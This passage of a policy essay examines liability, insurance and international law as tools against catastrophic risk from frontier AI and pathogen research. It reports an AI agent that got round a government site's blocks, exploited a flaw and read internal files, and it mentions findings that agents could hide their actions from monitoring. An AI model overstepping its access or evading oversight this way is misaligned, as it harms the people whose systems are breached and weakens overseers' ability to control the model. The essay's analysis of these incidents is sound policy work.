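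So far insurers have been cautious about AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers sell cover for ordinary AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. If the company in the example had $300 million of cover in total, halving the danger would reduce its fair premium by only $150,000 a year.

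### How nuclear operators share the cost

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with the same problem in American nuclear power. Each plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $15.5 billion. If that runs out, Congress must consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but it has not promised a particular amount. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

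The fund has been large enough so far. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American nuclear power plant. But Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, much of it for cleaning up and closing the plant.

The Price-Anderson Act caps each nuclear operator's liability, which weakens the operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents. But the act also gives every operator a stake in the safety of the others. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and an insurer they jointly own has used the institute's ratings to set premiums.

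A similar fund could work better for frontier AI than for biology. If each of five leading AI companies owed $20 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, each would have a strong reason to demand good safeguards from its rivals. They have the expertise to check one another, though a government would have to prevent them from using inspections to copy secrets or keep out newcomers. The United States has more than a thousand laboratories at biosafety level 3, which could not watch one another nearly as closely. Neither fund would come close to covering a $10 trillion loss, so the state would still bear most of it.

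### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have been disastrous, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

The company in the example imposes about $10 billion of expected harm that it could never pay for. Suppose its carelessness also has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that would reveal the same danger. If a court would award $20 billion after such an accident, and the company could afford to pay it, the company faces $10 billion in expected damages. A $1 billion precaution that halves both risks now saves the company $5 billion, so it takes the precaution.

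The method works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the company owns. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind, because the direct damage was modest but the same failures in a more capable model might have been disastrous. A court would have to estimate how likely a disaster was, and honest experts could differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court also said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm would rarely be constitutional. It has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, but an award thousands of times larger than the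 victim's loss would still be hard to justify.

Large awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because the regulator normally waives the penalty if they do. An AI company that expected to pay a $20 billion award would want its staff to record as little as possible about a strange alert. A law could reduce the award for a company that reported promptly and increase it for one that concealed the problem.

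### Putting a price on pathogen research

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of a risky experiment. Either a central panel would estimate that cost or the lab would have to buy insurance. The funder would then compare the experiment's full cost with its scientific value. Scientists would still judge that value, and nobody would have to put a price on the knowledge in advance.

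Agreeing on the price is difficult because estimates of the risk differ so widely. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of a 0.01% chance of causing one per laboratory-year implies a charge of $1 billion a year, which would end the research. If the true risk is a thousandth of that, the charge is $1 million. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory implies a charge of less than $1,000, which would hardly affect the budget.

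Even a rough price on the risk could influence which experiments scientists propose. If a laboratory could answer the same question with a weakened virus at a hundredth of the charge, it would have good reason to use one. Compulsory insurance would also apply to private companies, most of which the US policy on gain-of-function research cannot control. But a private insurer would cover only part of a pandemic's cost, so it would charge for only part of the risk. A government would have to collect the rest as a fee, which would require an official estimate of the risk.

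### Can the victims prove who caused the harm?

In an ordinary civil case, the victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. This is a serious problem in biology, where scientists still disagree about how the 1977 influenza strain got out and where COVID-19 came from. If a court thinks there is a 40% chance that a lab started a pandemic, the lab pays nothing. If a lab has only a one in five chance of being identified, the $25 million saving in the earlier example falls to $5 million.

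Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that a victim must prove which defendant caused the harm. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of a drug that had harmed her before birth, although she could not tell which company's pills her mother had taken. Each company could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. A similar approach might have suited the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in England, because the virus came from one of two neighbouring laboratories. It would suit most pandemics badly, because the alternative to a laboratory leak is often a natural origin.

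Even a proven escape may not lead to full compensation. English farmers sued after the 2007 outbreak over losses from restrictions on moving livestock, but in 2009 a judge rejected the claims of those whose own animals had not caught the disease. American courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In a pandemic, such rulings could exclude the many people who lose their businesses without ever catching the virus.

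AI incidents may be easier to trace. Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence nine days after the July attack began. But the company that the victim wants to sue usually has the most detailed records. In October, outside reviewers also found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden many of their actions from monitoring. A developer that lets people download a model may have no records of what the model does on their computers.

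Better evidence would therefore make liability more effective in both fields. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or working out who caused an outbreak, as a form of deterrence. Laboratories could confidentially file the genetic sequences of their dangerous strains, so that investigators could compare them with the strain in a new outbreak. AI companies could keep tamper-proof logs of their agents' actions. A new European product liability law, which applies to software sold from 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when this is too technically difficult to prove. Applying a similar presumption when a company's logs are missing would give companies a good reason to keep them.

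A biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help would combine the two problems. The victims would have to trace the pathogen to the attacker and then show that the chatbot's advice made a difference. The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than the chatbot, caused the deaths.

### What American lawmakers and courts have done

No federal law yet settles how far AI developers are liable. When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in November, it promised civil penalties for violations but did not mention compensation for victims. Such penalties apply only when a company breaks a rule, and the money normally goes to the government. Under strict liability, a company could owe damages even if it had followed every rule. Because Jacobs and her co-sponsors describe the bill as a floor for state laws, a state could probably add its own strict liability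 rule.

Some bills would make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, according to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) in the libertarian magazine Reason. The magazine objects that companies would have to spend time and money on excessive precautions before release, instead of on keeping America ahead in AI. Under legislation of this type, a developer would pay for harm from a defective product even after taking "all possible care", according to the law firm summary *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* (Leake & Andersson). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat more recently circulated another draft to help people sue AI developers. In November a group of business leaders, the Leadership Now Project,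 also called for AI liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues.

Another bill, proposed in June 2025 by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers from many lawsuits over errors if they published certain information about their models. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for work they did with AI, and reckless developers would lose the protection.

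An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone further on catastrophes by protecting developers from liability when people used their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The summary of *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) lists safety protocols and transparency reports among the bill's requirements. A developer could meet the requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Illinois enacted a different AI safety bill in July.

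The liability protection in SB 3444 would have changed a company's incentives only a little for a $10 trillion disaster, because the company could pay only a small fraction of the damage anyway. It would have mattered much more for a disaster costing $1 billion or $10 billion. A large developer could pay that much, so the threat of damages gives it a reason to be careful.

The best-known lawsuits concern individual deaths. In Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, parents sued over the suicides of teenagers who had formed close relationships with chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the Garcia case to proceed, including claims that treated the chatbot app as a product. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app is a product. Such cases may eventually establish what care a chatbot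 maker owes its users, but they offer little guidance on what a developer owes a stranger harmed by its AI agent.

### Should liability replace licensing?

Liability has an advantage over licensing because it uses what the company knows. A regulator has to find out which experiment or training run is dangerous, while the company often knows already and needs only a reason to act. Liability can take effect before anyone defines recursive self-improvement, updates a compute threshold or hires scarce experts. A start-up below every threshold would still owe damages for harm it caused, even if no legislator had thought of the danger.

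However, the worst outcomes would leave nobody to compensate and perhaps no court to award damages. Liability also fails when a company honestly underestimates the danger. Suppose the company in the earlier example could pay the full $10 trillion but believed its risk was a thousand times lower than it really was. It would expect the $1 billion precaution to save only $5 million, so it still wouldn't take it. Liability therefore does little about the unilateralist's curse, because the lab most optimistic about the risk is also the least worried about being sued.

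Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and worse when companies cannot pay or can escape a lawsuit. For smaller accidents, such as a broken ventilation system or a hacked customer, the company mostly does understand the risks better. A company that caused a pandemic could not pay for the harm and could escape a lawsuit. A company that lost control of an AI could not pay either, whether or not it could escape a lawsuit. Governments can sensibly rely on damages for the smaller accidents, but they need some power to stop the work that could cause the largest ones.

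Nuclear operators already need both insurance and a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant because operators were sleeping on duty, although nobody living nearby had an injury to sue over.

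## What can be done when the lab is in another country?

A regulator can close a plant in its own country, but its powers mostly stop at the border. Australia faced this limit in 2026, after an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, OpenAI had given the agent a test question about spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The website, which publishes statistics from the public health insurance scheme Medicare, blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent then found a flaw in the site, read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

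The later dates in this timeline come from documents released in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Those documents date the first two events a day later because of the time difference.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent broke into the Medicare statistics site |
| 11 August | 54 | OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing old tests |
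| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
| 11 September | 85 | The agency's security staff saw the email |
| 15 September | 89 | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the site offline |
| 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it |
| 24 September | 98 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it |

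OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to search its records. It then spent 30 days checking the facts and sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, argues that OpenAI may not have intended the break-in but was responsible for telling the government once it knew. The government was also slow, leaving the site online for more than five days after the warning arrived, but a legal deadline for OpenAI could have saved several weeks.

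### What Australian law could do

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have warned Australia about the breach much sooner, even with incomplete information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a duty to report such incidents, and acknowledged that whether to report was currently up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

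Australia already has a law against unauthorised access to restricted data, but it was written with human hackers in mind. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or someone in it had the necessary intention or knowledge. That would be very hard if the agent did something nobody had requested or foreseen. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

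On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered but did not publish. Under those quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government is to consider compulsory reporting with a deadline and explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. It also plans a regulator that can fine companies for failing to report quickly or for refusing independent tests, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A bill is due in 2027.

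Another recommendation is to consider making it a crime if a company's AI model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. The prosecutor does not have to show that the managers wanted the bribe, and the company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent one. An AI version would make the case depend on the company's safeguards rather than the AI agent's intent.

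Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. But to try an executive who lives in California, Australia would have to ask the United States for extradition, which normally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. Australia would still need evidence from the American company's computers.

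### When is a government responsible for a private lab?

Australia could try to hold the US government responsible instead, but international law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the act of its home state. One exception is when the company was following the state's instructions, but nothing suggests that OpenAI was. A state does, however, have a duty of due diligence to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states.

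The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide, and it awarded the United States $78,000. In 1941, about 15 years after the farmers began complaining, the tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. It also limited the smelter's emissions.

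In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two privately owned mills on a river the countries share. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that due diligence includes supervising private operators, and that a state must assess in advance the environmental effects of any project that might seriously harm a neighbour. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully, so the court let it stay open.

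In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on dangerous activities, and they fit pathogen research well. They apply even when the probability of disastrous harm is low. Under them, a state should authorise the activity beforehand and notify the countries at risk. However, states have never turned the articles into a treaty. The articles also cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they clearly apply to an escaped virus but probably not to an AI agent that reads another country's files. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace.

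A claim over the Medicare breach would probably fail anyway, because the harm was minor and the United States had little warning in June that something like it might happen, though that excuse would be weaker now. Even in a more serious case, a state that took reasonable care would not have broken its duty, however many people died.

A country with a good claim may also have nowhere to bring it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. National courts are little help, because foreign governments are usually immune from lawsuits. When Missouri sued China and the Wuhan Institute of Virology over COVID-19, an appeals court allowed only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim, but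 China had refused to take part in the case and does not recognise the judgment.

### The rules on biological weapons

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons anywhere under its control, including those made by private companies. But the convention allows work with pathogens for peaceful purposes, so it doesn't forbid a vaccine company from making horsepox or a university from trying to make mirror bacteria, even if the work is unwise.

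The convention has no inspectors either. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put business secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance but gave few details of how it would work.

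The Security Council added to these duties in 2004 with Resolution 1540, after it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology. The resolution requires every UN member, including those outside the convention, to pass laws that ban private groups from making biological weapons. Members must also keep track of related materials, secure them and control their export. A committee reads reports from governments and helps those governments find assistance, but it cannot inspect labs. The resolution is useful against theft and deliberate misuse, though it requires nothing specific about accidents or misjudged research.

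If a pathogen escapes, the International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the outbreak may be an international emergency. This duty applies whether the outbreak began in a laboratory or a market, but it starts only after the pathogen has begun to spread.

### Could the rule for private spaceflight work?

States have accepted much more responsibility for private companies in space. In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate there, while the United States wanted to allow companies. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires a state to authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space. If a company breaks the treaty, the state is responsible, as it would be for its own space agency, even if it took reasonable care.

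A related 1972 convention makes the state that launches an object into space liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

Supervision under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty can follow a company abroad. In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared the satellites would be too small to track. The company later paid a $900,000 penalty. The case is encouraging evidence that a government can penalize a company for what it does abroad, but the refusal did not keep the satellites from reaching orbit.

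If a treaty like this covered AI, the US government would have had to answer to Australia for OpenAI's agent, so it would have had its own reason to ask about the company's safeguards. In biology, governments would have to authorise dangerous experiments even when a private donor paid for them. Canada's licensing law already does part of this.

The space model is hard to copy for pandemics and AI. Rocket launches are easy to see, and it is usually clear who launched them, but scientists may never agree on which lab, if any, started a pandemic. With AI, it may be unclear which state should be responsible. An American company might train a model in Abu Dhabi, and a customer in Brazil might run it on a server in Ireland. If the developer lets people download the model, nobody can supervise every copy.

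The politics were also easier in 1967, when there were hardly any private space companies to protect. Under a similar treaty today, the United States would be accepting open-ended liability for some of its most valuable companies. A treaty that required supervision without automatic compensation would be easier to agree on. It could cover most frontier AI with few members, since the leading developers are mainly in the United States and China. Covering dangerous pathogens would take a great many more.

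### Using access to customers

A country can set conditions on what companies sell there without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it, and the European Commission can now enforce it. Such pressure can work quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

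The agent that broke into the Medicare site was running an internal test and was not a product on sale in Australia, so a rule covering only products would not have applied to it. Australia could instead require any company that sells AI there to report incidents and control its internal tests, wherever they take place. Bot Mutiny lists security controls "across all stages of development and deployment" among the obligations the government is considering.

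A small country has less bargaining power than the EU because a company might leave. The country may also face pressure from the US government, which has already criticised Australia's rules for social media companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If several countries adopted the same reporting rule, they would be harder to ignore, and a company would have only one set of procedures to follow.

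The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, and can block imports from those that fail. An importing country could add biosafety to such inspections. They would then cover a foreign vaccine manufacturer, but not a research lab that exports nothing. Funders can sometimes influence those labs by attaching safety conditions to grants. The United States refuses to fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", so it avoids paying for dangerous work there but also loses that influence over how the work is done.

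### Testing another country's models

Britain has tried to learn about foreign AI models by testing them before release. Its AI Security Institute depends on the companies for access. In autumn 2026 it emerged that the institute also depended on the US government.

The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. By 11 October it had withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change of attitude.

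Britain has its access back, but the administration could make the same request again. The institute would then have to wait until a model was public, when attackers could use it too. Britain could pass a law requiring companies to allow early testing if they want to sell AI there, but a company might then have to choose between British law and a request from its own government.

### The talks between the United States and China

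Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September to set up a system for warning each other about AI incidents. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The next talks were due in Shenzhen around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

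The plan was still vague just before the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no one had publicly explained who would staff the channel or how an alert would be handled. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report.

Nuclear power has a clearer rule. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to tell other countries immediately if a nuclear accident may affect them, and to say what happened, when and where.

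An AI agreement could copy that wording, but a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took 30 days to tell the country whose website its agent had entered. The American side of the channel will be no faster unless a binding rule makes companies report promptly to Washington. Australia would also get no warning from a channel between two other governments unless one of them passed it on.

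### Do strict rules drive labs abroad?

Labs sometimes move to countries with weaker rules, as when Make Sunsets took its balloons from Mexico to the United States. But the history of biotechnology suggests that such moves are less common than opponents of regulation often imply.

In the 1970s American rules required the highest level of containment for some work with human genes, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned work at that level. So in 1978 a Harvard team led by the biologist Walter Gilbert went to Porton Down, a British military research site with very strict containment, to try to clone the human insulin gene. Cambridge had also made the federal safety guidelines binding on private companies in 1977. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found in Switzerland, still opened laboratories in Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

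Funding restrictions can have a larger effect. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below what they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came in the first few years, and American scientists recovered partly by working with colleagues abroad. The dispute was about ethics rather than safety, but the case suggests that some research will move, at least for a while.

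There is less evidence for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still based in California almost a year after SB 53 took effect, but the law requires little, and a company that moved would still have to comply if it did business there. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that the country would have to change its copyright law to attract AI training. Copyright holders dispute this. If the companies are right, Australia's strict law has kept out training but not their products, so a company can escape a country's rules on training more easily than its rules on what is sold there.

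Rules are only one factor in where a frontier developer chooses to operate. It also needs huge amounts of electricity, scarce chips and staff who may not want to move, and US export controls on chips limit where it could go. Some governments want to host labs so that they can supervise them. Information Age reports that Australian security agencies have argued for training AI models in Australia because it would give the government "access and influence".

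Even a few relocations could matter if the labs became more dangerous after moving. Suppose ten labs each have a 0.1% chance a year of starting a pandemic, or about 1% in total. Their government bans the work, eight stop, and two move to a country where poor containment triples the risk. The total falls to about 0.6%, so the ban still lowers the risk for everyone, including people in the new host country. But if four moved, the total would be 1.2%, higher than before the ban. A government can reduce the number that move by applying its rules to its own companies abroad, as the United States did with Swarm, and by agreeing on common standards with the countries where labs are most likely to move.
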